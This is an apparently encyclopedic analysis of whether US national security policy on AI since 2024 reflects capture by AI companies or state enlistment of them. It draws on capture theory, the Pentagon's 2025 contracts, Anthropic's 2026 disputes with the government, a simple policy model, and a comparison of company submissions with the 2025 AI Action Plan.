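# Industry capture of national security policy versus state enlistment of AI firms

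## AI companies and governments since 2024, and two readings of their convergence

Since 2024 the largest American AI companies and the US government have moved closer on military work, chip exports, data centres and policy toward China. Some people who study this convergence hold that the companies have steered national security policy toward their commercial interests. Others hold that the government has enlisted the companies in its rivalry with China, mostly by paying them and sometimes by punishing them. The dispute mainly concerns the makers of frontier models (AI models with the highest or nearly the highest general capability for their time) and the firms that supply their chips.

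On July 14, 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to the notice from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps largely by itself. The contracts can be cited as evidence both that industry has captured national security policy and that the state is enlisting AI firms.

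The case for industry influence begins in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and closer ties with commercial AI providers, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Four years later, the Pentagon was describing its own method as a "commercial-first approach". On this reading, the Pentagon became the customer that industry figures had asked for.

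Someone who thinks the government is in charge can point to the terms of the awards. The Pentagon picked the suppliers, set the ceilings and spread the work over four rivals, which made it easier to do without any one of them. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that earlier that summer President Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk, who owns xAI. But xAI still got its award, so the threat is weak evidence that the government was in command. The awards fit both readings because the Pentagon wanted the models and the companies wanted the business.

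### Capture

Capture means that a policy made for the public ends up serving the industry it concerns, because of that industry's own influence. The last clause is the demanding one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
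- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An industry can profit from a policy without having captured it. Carpenter and Moss give a cautionary example from 1892, when the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since the commission would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator, but it shows only that one interested lawyer expected them to. Some evidence in the AI debate is similarly limited. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". The advertisement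 is good evidence of what Wang wanted, but it does not show that he influenced policy.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would do better with no policy, or with an entirely new one, and weak when the policy still does more good than harm despite the industry's influence. For example, a chip export rule could serve some company's interest and still be worth having.

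Their book is about regulators, but much of security policy involves the Pentagon buying things rather than regulating anyone. To include defence contracts, a definition of capture has to be as wide as the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's. His definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers special interests that affect "state intervention in any of its forms".

Capture can occur without bribes or bad faith. In epistemic capture, officials sincerely hold a view of the threat or the technology that the industry supplied. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, use the term for industry influence over universities and the press, which is one route by which such views reach officials. They annotated 100 news articles and found 249 instances of mechanisms that enable capture. "National Interest" was among the three narratives most often used to justify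 these mechanisms. They acknowledge that these counts do not measure how much capture there is. Epistemic capture may also fail the test of intent, because a company that believes its own warnings about China may press them on officials without meaning to bend policy away from the public interest.

The result can be looser or tighter rules, though most of the worry is about looser ones. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 expert interviews, in which the main concern was that capture would leave AI regulation absent, weak or tilted toward certain goals. Company submissions to the government give some support to this concern. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI arguing that state-level AI rules could undermine national security, and Google asking for federal action to preempt, or override, state laws that affect frontier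 models.

A large firm may also welcome a costly rule because smaller rivals cannot afford it. Carpenter and Moss discuss an American standard for cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1992 that big firms, once they complied with it, stopped asking for changes because the expense kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia or public support could also explain why the firms stopped asking. An expensive testing requirement for AI models could also shut out small developers, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that technology firms have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. They may be more willing to support rules that burden foreign rivals. Controls on chip exports burden Chinese developers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter ones. Nvidia,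 which loses sales because of the controls, calls them "misguided".

### Enlistment and mutual dependence

Enlistment means that a government uses contracts, favours, permissions or penalties to make companies serve its strategy, even when they would rather not. CERRE (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, describes US federal policy as moving away from the market, toward state influence over the whole chain of AI technology, and closer to the Chinese model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a national strategic asset and asks how willing governments are to cut other countries off from it.

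*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues from history that every civilian technology with serious military uses ends up under government authority in its security applications. It cites telecommunications networks, which private firms built and governments then regulated, later demanding access for national security. This is a broad claim, and even if it holds, it leaves open who writes the rules. Railroads, for example, also came under government authority, yet they are the textbook case of alleged industry capture.

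In a third reading, mutual dependence, each side needs the other and neither leads on every issue. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* contrasts AI with the nuclear arms race because most AI breakthroughs come from industry. A government that wants the best models therefore has to get them from companies. The companies depend on Washington for defence contracts, export licences and relief from state laws. This is probably the easiest of the three readings to believe, but it is also the hardest to refute unless its supporters say in advance which side they expect to win each kind of dispute.

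The two readings lead to different predictions when a company and a government want different things. Under capture, policy should move toward the company's position, and officials should drop demands that cost the company money. Under enlistment, the government should hold to its demand while the company complies or is penalized for refusing. If the company and the government depend on each other, the winner should vary by issue according to which side can more easily do without the other, and many disputes should end with the two sides exchanging concessions.

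For example, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and it did. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that officials had shown it only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Up to this point, the government appears to be directing the company.

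Eighteen days later the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. This exchange fits the idea of mutual dependence. Helping with standards also gives the company influence over rules that may later apply to it, so anyone studying capture would want to watch what it does there.

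### The actors

- **OpenAI** makes ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- **Anthropic**, which former OpenAI researchers founded, makes the Claude models, including Fable and Mythos.
- **Google** makes the Gemini models and designs AI chips of its own.
- **Meta**, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for its Llama models, which anyone could download.
- **xAI** is Musk's AI company and makes the chatbot Grok.
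- **Nvidia** designs the leading chips for training and running AI models.
- **The White House** sets federal AI policy through plans and executive orders, including a 2026 order on testing models before release.
- **The Pentagon**, or Department of Defense, buys AI systems. It can also issue a supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which bars the supplier from some or all defence work.
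- **The Commerce Department** runs export controls, the rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad.
- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements.
- **Congress** controls the defence budget and can pass binding laws on AI.
- **The Chinese state** directs AI through national plans; Chinese AI companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Huawei.

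"The government" in this list is several bodies, and they often disagree. Biden administration officials tried to slow China by restricting its supply of advanced chips. Under Trump, the adviser David Sacks argued that America wins if the world, including China, runs on American technology. When the Trump administration loosened chip exports in 2025, a letter quoted in Phenomenal World (2025) called the decision "a strategic misstep". Its signatories included security experts and former officials from Trump's first term. California and New York have passed AI laws at odds with the federal approach.

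Courts have also split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A California judge found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

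The AI industry is divided, so a government that punishes one company may be helping that company's competitors or their investors. Transformer traces ties between Trump's senior AI appointees and a circle of investors and companies that includes Andreessen Horowitz, Peter Thiel and Scale AI. (Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.) Anthropic's defeats are therefore evidence against capture by Anthropic, but much weaker evidence against capture by others.

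### Timeline, January 2024 to December 2026

- **January 2024:** OpenAI removes the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful AI models.
- **November 2024:** Meta opens its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI; DeepSeek releases its R1 model the same day.
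- **July 14, 2025:** The Pentagon announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration agrees to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **Early 2026:** The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- **June 12, 2026:** An export control directive leads Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
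- **June 30, 2026:** The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models.
- **August 27, 2026:** A federal judge in California strikes down the designation of Anthropic.
- **September 25, 2026:** A federal appeals court upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one.

### Why the question bears on safety

In the debate over AI safety, a restraint is any rule, agreement or practice that slows, stops or sets conditions on the development or release of AI systems not shown to be safe. It has to bind whoever decides the pace of development. If companies decide it, through officials who have absorbed their views, a safety law must withstand the same influence both when legislators draft it and when agencies enforce it. If governments decide it, a company can keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model only as long as the government allows it, so the restraint must bind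 the state, and probably a rival state too.

The June 2026 order took a frontier model off the market within hours, faster than any safety law then in force was likely to. The letter ordering this gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that Congress has written into law and that is based on technical facts.

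## Theories of who leads, and why shared policy cannot show it

A policy that suits both the government and the AI companies, as the Pentagon's 2025 awards did, is poor evidence of who was leading. Scholars faced the same problem decades ago when they studied railroads, oil, banks and weapons makers. Their theories differ on who leads, and almost as much on what evidence would show it.

### Industry in the lead

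George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic statement of capture theory, argues that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler starts from the fact that only a state can lawfully compel people. An industry that gains the use of this power may get subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken rival products or fix prices. Each voter loses only a little from such a favour, usually too little to justify the effort of finding out about it. The industry has far more at stake, and it can offer a political party votes and money. A legislator who refuses these favours therefore makes well-funded opponents, while most of the voters who save a few dollars each will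 not notice.

One of Stigler's examples is a security policy whose purpose he inferred from its form. The United States then limited oil imports by quota, on the ground that it needed a domestic supply in case of war. Stigler put the cost to Americans at $5 billion or more a year. He argued that if defence had been the aim, a tariff would have served it more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits from shutting out foreign oil. In his view, the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

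AI policies that companies defend on security grounds raise the same question of whether a policy less profitable to them would have provided as much security. But an awkward policy may also come from ordinary political compromise. The smallest oil refiners, for example, received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, a split the big oil companies would hardly have chosen.

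Stigler's main statistical evidence comes from state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every state had by the early 1930s. Railroads were losing freight to trucks and wanted the limits low. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that limits were higher in states where farms had many trucks, railroad hauls were long (trucks competed mostly over short distances) and roads were good. Together these factors accounted for half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, which Stigler called "not robust".

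The truck figures suggest that the limits followed the interests at stake. They do not show how the railroads got the limits they wanted, and a state trying only to protect its highways would also have considered the quality of its roads. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's five weaknesses.

In a later note, which Carpenter and Moss quote, Stigler wrote that analysts should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. This is also true of AI policy, since some company will be satisfied whether Washington loosens or tightens chip export rules.

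Carpenter and Moss's three-part test is meant to fix this weakness by requiring evidence of what the industry intended and did. Even their best American case falls short of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, admitted no new major carriers between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote, but Carpenter and Moss consider it unproven that the airlines' actions caused this. They accept that such a strict test will miss some real capture, but they think people now see capture too often rather than too rarely. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think capture had yet happened to American AI policy.

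The industries Stigler studied mostly wanted more regulation, to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive capture*, in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement. For example, in the 1990s and early 2000s two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. AI companies that ask the federal government to override state AI laws are asking for something similar. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by an agency is more likely to be capture than deregulation by elected legislators. By that standard, an act of Congress preempting state AI laws would be harder to call capture than an agency ruling with the same effect.

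People who accept Stigler's account often conclude that the government should regulate less. *Law Proofing the Future*, for example, argues that companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape any special rules for AI, so lawmakers should mostly rely on the general law of harm, fraud and contract. But if the industry wants no special rules, following this advice would give it what it wants.

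Officials may also favour an industry because they have come to agree with it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) asks why American bank regulators sided with the banks so often before the crisis of 2007. In 2003, one agency proposed to free national banks from more state laws. It received over 2,700 comments, and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it. Money or the hope of a job at a bank might explain some of this. Kwak adds three influences that need no exchange of favours. Officials tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially.

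Kwak's evidence comes largely from experiments. In one, volunteers gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders, although the groups were meaningless. In another, Swiss officer trainees trusted their own platoon more than other platoons, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. People also offered more money to the "stars" of a trivia quiz, whom the experimenters had in effect picked by chance. None of the participants was acting as a regulator, and Kwak has to rely more on anecdote for real agencies. For instance, a resident bank supervisor at one large financial firm said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken the supervisor for a member of the new consumer protection bureau.

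Kwak concedes that it is usually impossible to prove such influences decided a policy, because officials also have plausible reasons for their beliefs. Deregulating banks was a respectable idea before the financial crisis, as racing China on AI is now. Carpenter and Moss apply the same three-part test to cultural capture without allowing for this difficulty.

Weapons buying has its own version of capture theory. *The Politics of Defense Contracting* (Adams 1981) described an "iron triangle" of Congress, the Pentagon and the defence contractors. Contractors bring jobs and campaign money to members of Congress, Congress votes the Pentagon its budget, and the Pentagon spends it with the contractors. The phrase had already appeared in a California newspaper in December 1974 (Popik, *Iron Triangle*). Adams examined the eight most powerful contractors, including Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop.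 The channels he studied included research work, Washington offices, campaign contributions, the hiring of government personnel and seats on federal advisory committees.

This kind of evidence is more direct than Stigler's correlations because it records what the companies did. It is weaker evidence of who leads, since the Pentagon and Congress also gain from the arrangement. The comparison with AI is also loose, because a maker of fighter jets has few customers besides governments, while AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public. AI companies therefore have less to lose than Northrop did from displeasing the Pentagon, unless the government can also disrupt their sales to other customers.

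### The state in the lead

The political scientist Linda Weiss studied a similar network of agencies and companies and concluded that the government leads it. The "national security state" in her book *America Inc.?* (2014) includes the Pentagon and the CIA, but also civilian bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Since World War II these agencies have promoted technologies they believed would keep America ahead of its rivals. They invested in companies, used government purchases to build up the ones they favoured, and created ventures that were part public and part private. Weiss calls this relationship "governed interdependence". The agencies need companies to innovate and the companies benefit from public money, but the agencies decide which technologies matter.

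Weiss's evidence comes from the history of institutions. IBM developed its computer skills while working on SAGE, the Pentagon's early-warning radar system. The software for Google Earth came out of research supported by In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm funded mostly by the CIA. The agencies often wanted companies to sell such products to the public, because the government could then buy them more cheaply off the shelf. So on Weiss's account, a company can make large profits from a security policy without leading it. The agencies did not need a master plan, either. The historian Alex Roland, reviewing *America Inc.?*, stresses that the system grew by expedience.

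Weiss's *Re-emergence of Great Power Conflict and US Economic Statecraft* (2021) argues that the American drive for technological superiority had begun to weaken after almost two decades of "asymmetric threats", and that rivalry with China revived it. If this is right, security agencies had their own reasons to want fast progress in AI well before the current wave of company lobbying. But the dates do not clearly separate state motives from industry influence, because the commission chaired by Google's former chief executive also called for much more Pentagon spending on AI in 2021. Weiss's older cases also differ from today's AI companies, which grew mostly on private investment.

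A state can also use companies it did not build up. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Private firms build networks for payments and data, and much of the traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic or cut an opponent off. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian service banks use to send each other payment messages. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

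The SWIFT case is good evidence that governments can use a private network for their own purposes. Washington has similar power over the leading American AI developers and chip designers, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. But a government could use this power on the advice of those companies or their competitors.

### The same policy from different causes

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why a policy alone cannot show whether industry or the state leads. It is loosely based on *Protection for Sale*, a 1994 article by the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, in which a government sets tariffs by weighing campaign contributions against the welfare of voters in general. The resulting compromise gives organised industries extra weight.

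Let p stand for the amount of restraint in AI policy, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible). The government's own view of national security favours a level s, and the companies favour a level f. The weight L measures the companies' influence: at L = 1, their preference counts as much as the government's own view. The government chooses the p that minimises

(p − s)² + L(p − f)²

The first term is the cost to officials of departing from their own view, and the second is the cost of displeasing the companies. Setting the derivative, 2(p − s) + 2L(p − f), to zero gives

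p = (s + Lf) / (1 + L)

which is a weighted average of what the two sides want.

Suppose the companies want very little restraint (f = 0.1). In a captured state, officials would prefer much more (s = 0.7), but the companies have great influence (L = 5), so policy comes out at (0.7 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.20. In another state, officials want speed for their own reasons, perhaps to stay ahead of China. They favour little restraint (s = 0.22) and hardly listen to the companies (L = 0.2), so policy comes out at (0.22 + 0.02) / 1.2 = 0.20 again.

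Someone who sees only the policy and how content the companies are with it cannot tell these two states apart. Many other states would look the same. With f = 0.1, policy is 0.20 whenever s = 0.2 + 0.1L, such as when s = 0.4 and L = 2.

The two states respond differently when s or f changes. If an alarming event, such as a serious accident with an AI system, raises s by 0.3 in both states, policy in the captured state moves only to 0.25, because policy there reflects only a sixth of any change in the officials' view. In the state that wanted speed for its own reasons, policy moves to 0.45. If the companies change their minds and f rises by 0.3 instead, policy moves to 0.45 in the captured state and only to 0.25 in the other.

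| | Officials' view (s) | Companies' influence (L) | Policy at first | After an alarming event | After companies want more restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured state | 0.70 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| State that wants speed for its own reasons | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| State whose view the companies changed | 0.22 (earlier 0.70) | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The last row of the table shows epistemic capture. Officials first favoured s = 0.7, but company claims, perhaps about how close China was to catching up, lowered this to 0.22. The companies now have little direct influence and do not need it. Had officials kept their original view, policy would have been (0.7 + 0.02) / 1.2 = 0.60, so the claims removed two thirds of the restraint. Afterwards, this state behaves exactly like one that always wanted speed. It responds strongly to an accident and gives the companies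 little when they ask for something new, and its officials could honestly deny that they take instructions from industry.

To tell these two states apart, a researcher has to trace where the officials' beliefs came from. Useful evidence would include when officials first held a view, who gave them the figures behind it, and whether intelligence agencies had reached it independently. The answer may still be unclear because, as Kwak points out, people usually have several grounds for a belief. And if the companies gave officials an accurate account of Chinese progress, officials learned something from an interested party, and the fall in s is not necessarily capture.

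### When a company complies

The model so far describes the government's choice. A company that receives a demand from the government has a choice too. It complies when the cost of complying (c) is no more than the value of the contract it would otherwise lose (v) plus the penalty for refusing (k):

c ≤ v + k

The cost of complying with a demand includes lost customers, staff who resign in protest, and whatever the company's leaders would give up to keep to their principles. If a contract is worth $200 million to a company and complying would cost it $500 million, the company will refuse unless it expects a penalty of at least $300 million for refusing.

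Compliance is therefore weak evidence of enlistment unless one knows how much it cost the company. A company that wanted to do the work anyway gives up nothing by agreeing. If complying costs a company $100 million, the $200 million contract is reason enough to accept, and the government has simply bought a service. If complying costs $400 million, only the threat of a penalty can explain why the company agreed, and the case for enlistment is strongest. Sometimes no contract is at stake. Anthropic, for example, obeyed the June 2026 order, presumably because defying it would have harmed the company more than obeying.

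A company's response to a government demand depends on the penalty it expects. If the Pentagon relies on the company's models, excluding the company would also hurt the Pentagon, so the company may doubt the threat. A refusal can therefore mean that complying would have badly hurt the company or that the company did not expect the government to act.

### What the model leaves out

The model has one government, one industry and fixed preferences. Real AI companies often want opposite things, and then their influence can cancel out. Suppose officials favour 0.5, one company wants 0.1, another wants 0.9, and all three preferences count equally. Policy is then (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5, which is what the officials wanted. An observer might conclude that the companies have no influence, although together they have twice the officials' weight.

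A single value of s also cannot represent a government whose departments and courts disagree. The model has no term for the public interest, so it can show that companies moved policy away from what officials wanted, but not that this made the public worse off.

The test of an alarming event is harder to use in practice than in the table, because nobody observes s directly. If policy rises by only 0.05 after an accident, companies may have blocked a strong response, or officials may not have been very alarmed. In the state that wants speed for its own reasons, a rise in s of 0.06 would produce the same small change. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would need a separate measure of the officials' alarm, such as internal assessments or testimony.

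Preferences on both sides also change over time. The last row of the table covers companies changing officials' views, but the government can also change what companies prefer. A company that comes to rely on military contracts may hire people who believe in the work and lose those who do not, until its preferences match the Pentagon's. The government would then have fully enlisted the company, and there would be no disagreement between them to observe.

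## How company claims about China entered US policy

In March 2025, the largest American AI companies told the White House in writing what they wanted from it and why. Four months later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a strategy for federal AI policy. Comparing these documents is a way to check a common account of epistemic capture, in which a company warns of a threat from China and asks for a policy to meet it, officials repeat the warning, and the policy follows.

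The timing complicates the account in which companies brought the China argument into US policy. On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. The government asked the public for ideas two weeks later, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official record of the replies. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that officials had made it clear before the mid-March deadline that beating China was a major priority. OpenAI opened its submission with a sentence from the president's order, so on the general aim it was repeating the government.

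### What the companies asked for

OpenAI (2025) relied on claims about China more than the others did. It described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which set out an ambition rather than a forecast. OpenAI conceded that R1, the model DeepSeek had released in January, was at best level with several American models, but still took it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

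OpenAI then cited this threat to support specific requests. By its count, state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. It argued that such laws would help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed that companies voluntarily work with federal testers and get protection from state rules on frontier models.

OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would train their models on copyrighted works regardless of the law. It said that if American companies could not do the same under fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI, which The New York Times was suing for copyright infringement at the time, also asked the government to give its views on lawsuits where necessary.

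Meta gave its submission to the newsletter Platformer but did not publish it. Most of it defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta argued that export controls on such models would let DeepSeek and other Chinese companies set the world's standard. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted works is fair use.

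Meta had defended open models on similar grounds before R1 existed, so DeepSeek gave it a better example for a request it was already making. When a Commerce Department agency asked about open models in early 2024, Meta (2024) supported common standards for measuring risk but wanted to keep deciding for itself which models to release. The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI* reports that Meta also warned that restrictions would let other countries take the lead.

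Anthropic (2025) used the rivalry with China to ask for a larger government role. In its tests, DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It also wanted export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China, and on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the view of Platformer, whose author's partner works at Anthropic, the company was presenting its safety concerns as security concerns so that they would be heard.

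Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China only in a passage about patents. Google still asked for much of what OpenAI wanted, including federal override of state laws and access to copyrighted works for training. It also said developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. Google therefore made these requests without relying on the China argument, and was about as successful with them as OpenAI was.

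### What the government granted

The companies disagreed most about chips. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on advanced AI chip imports. Fortune (2025) found that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the middle tier, and Google objected to the rule as a burden on American cloud companies.

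The table sets the main requests beside the government's earlier position and the result by the end of July 2025.

| Request | Who asked | Government's earlier position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | In favour | Granted |
| Faster government buying of AI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | In favour | Granted |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Against burdensome rules in general | Partly granted, through pressure on state funding |
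| Freedom to release open models | Meta | Divided | Granted |
| Federal capacity to test models for security risks | Anthropic; also OpenAI and Google, as a voluntary scheme | Cutting staff at the agencies responsible | Granted as a voluntary scheme |
| Fair use for AI training | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Unclear | Absent from the plan |
| Looser chip limits for friendly countries | OpenAI, Google | Inherited Biden's rule | Granted in May, when the Commerce Department dropped the rule |
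| Controls on the H20 chip | Anthropic | Supported chip controls in Trump's first term | Granted in April, reversed in July |
| Bans on Huawei chips and risky Chinese models | OpenAI | Hostile to Huawei | Partly granted, with no general ban on Chinese models |

The companies got much of what they asked for, but often on matters where the government already agreed with them. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" Anthropic's submission. This could mean that officials took the company's advice, or only that both wanted the same thing. Requests that met resistance inside the government are better evidence of company influence.

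Open models are one such case. In November 2024, after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's Llama, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Michael McCaul called for a bill that could have stopped American companies from releasing open-weight models (CNAS, *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, 2024). Some members of the Trump administration also worried that China was benefiting from shared American technology. Trump's AI plan nonetheless credited open models with "geostrategic value". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected.

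Meta got the policy it wanted despite real opposition, but many others wanted it too. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, and Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) found support for open models among academic bodies as well as businesses. In July 2024, the Biden administration's telecommunications agency had also advised against restricting open models. Meta's influence is plausible but hard to separate from that of the other supporters.

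The case that Anthropic influenced policy is stronger on federal testing. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which tested models under Biden, while the administration was cutting the institute's staff and seemed to be moving away from testing. The institute survived under a new name, CAISI, and the plan gave it a role in evaluating frontier models for security risks. But OpenAI and Google also wanted federal evaluations, provided they were voluntary, and the version that survived was voluntary.

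On copyright, officials repeated the companies' claim, but the plan did not address the issue. At the launch on July 23, Trump argued that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every book or article a model learns from, and added that China does not pay. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) suggested that the president may lack the authority to settle the matter. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still complaining that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones in training data, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

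The federal effort to block state AI laws comes closest to showing the full sequence from company claim to policy. OpenAI made its argument about China in March. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May, and that the ban's supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate then removed the ban, according to Construction Dive. Later in July, the plan proposed withholding federal funds from states with burdensome AI rules, and in December Trump issued an order against state laws. Supporters of the ban may have taken the argument from OpenAI, but they could also have got it from other lobbyists or thought of it themselves.

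The government set conditions in return. Trump signed three executive orders with the plan. According to TIME, two would speed up construction permits and promote exports of American AI, while the third barred federal agencies from buying AI "infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas". The companies had not asked for this condition in their published submissions. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the plan to bring substantial new obligations for AI developers, especially those with federal contracts. These conditions look like mild enlistment, since a company that objects can give up federal sales, although few seem likely to.

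### Data centres, land and power

The companies got the most help with infrastructure, where the government had begun to act before they filed their requests. On January 21, 2025, Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan for private investors to put up to $500 billion into American data centres over four years. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity, and he described China as a competitor.

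In its submission seven weeks later, OpenAI asked for AI infrastructure to be exempted from environmental review on national security grounds. It also supported loans, tax credits, guarantees and government commitments to buy computing power, all of which it said the administration had already proposed. Anthropic estimated that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. It wanted a national target of 50 extra gigawatts for AI by that year, and suggested building data centres and power plants on federal property. It warned that without enough power, American developers might move abroad, where hostile governments could steal their technology.

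The projects covered by Trump's July order on permits included data centres with at least $500 million of committed investment. The order directed agencies to simplify environmental reviews, offer federal land and consider loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments. These measures closely match OpenAI's list, but OpenAI had attributed much of that list to the administration, so the similarity doesn't show who thought of them first.

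A week before leaving office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres. Developers would have had to pay the full cost of building them, supply enough clean power to match their needs and cooperate with government evaluations of the security risks of models on the sites. Trump's July order revoked Biden's and offered land without the evaluation requirement. The government thus gave up a way to restrain AI companies without a new law, since any company that wanted the land would have had to accept the evaluations.

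In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research. The next month, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. In March 2025, Google had asked for more partnerships with the laboratories, and OpenAI for more access to government data. In exchange, the companies contribute models, computing power and expertise to research goals the government chooses, and must accept rules on security and ownership of the results.

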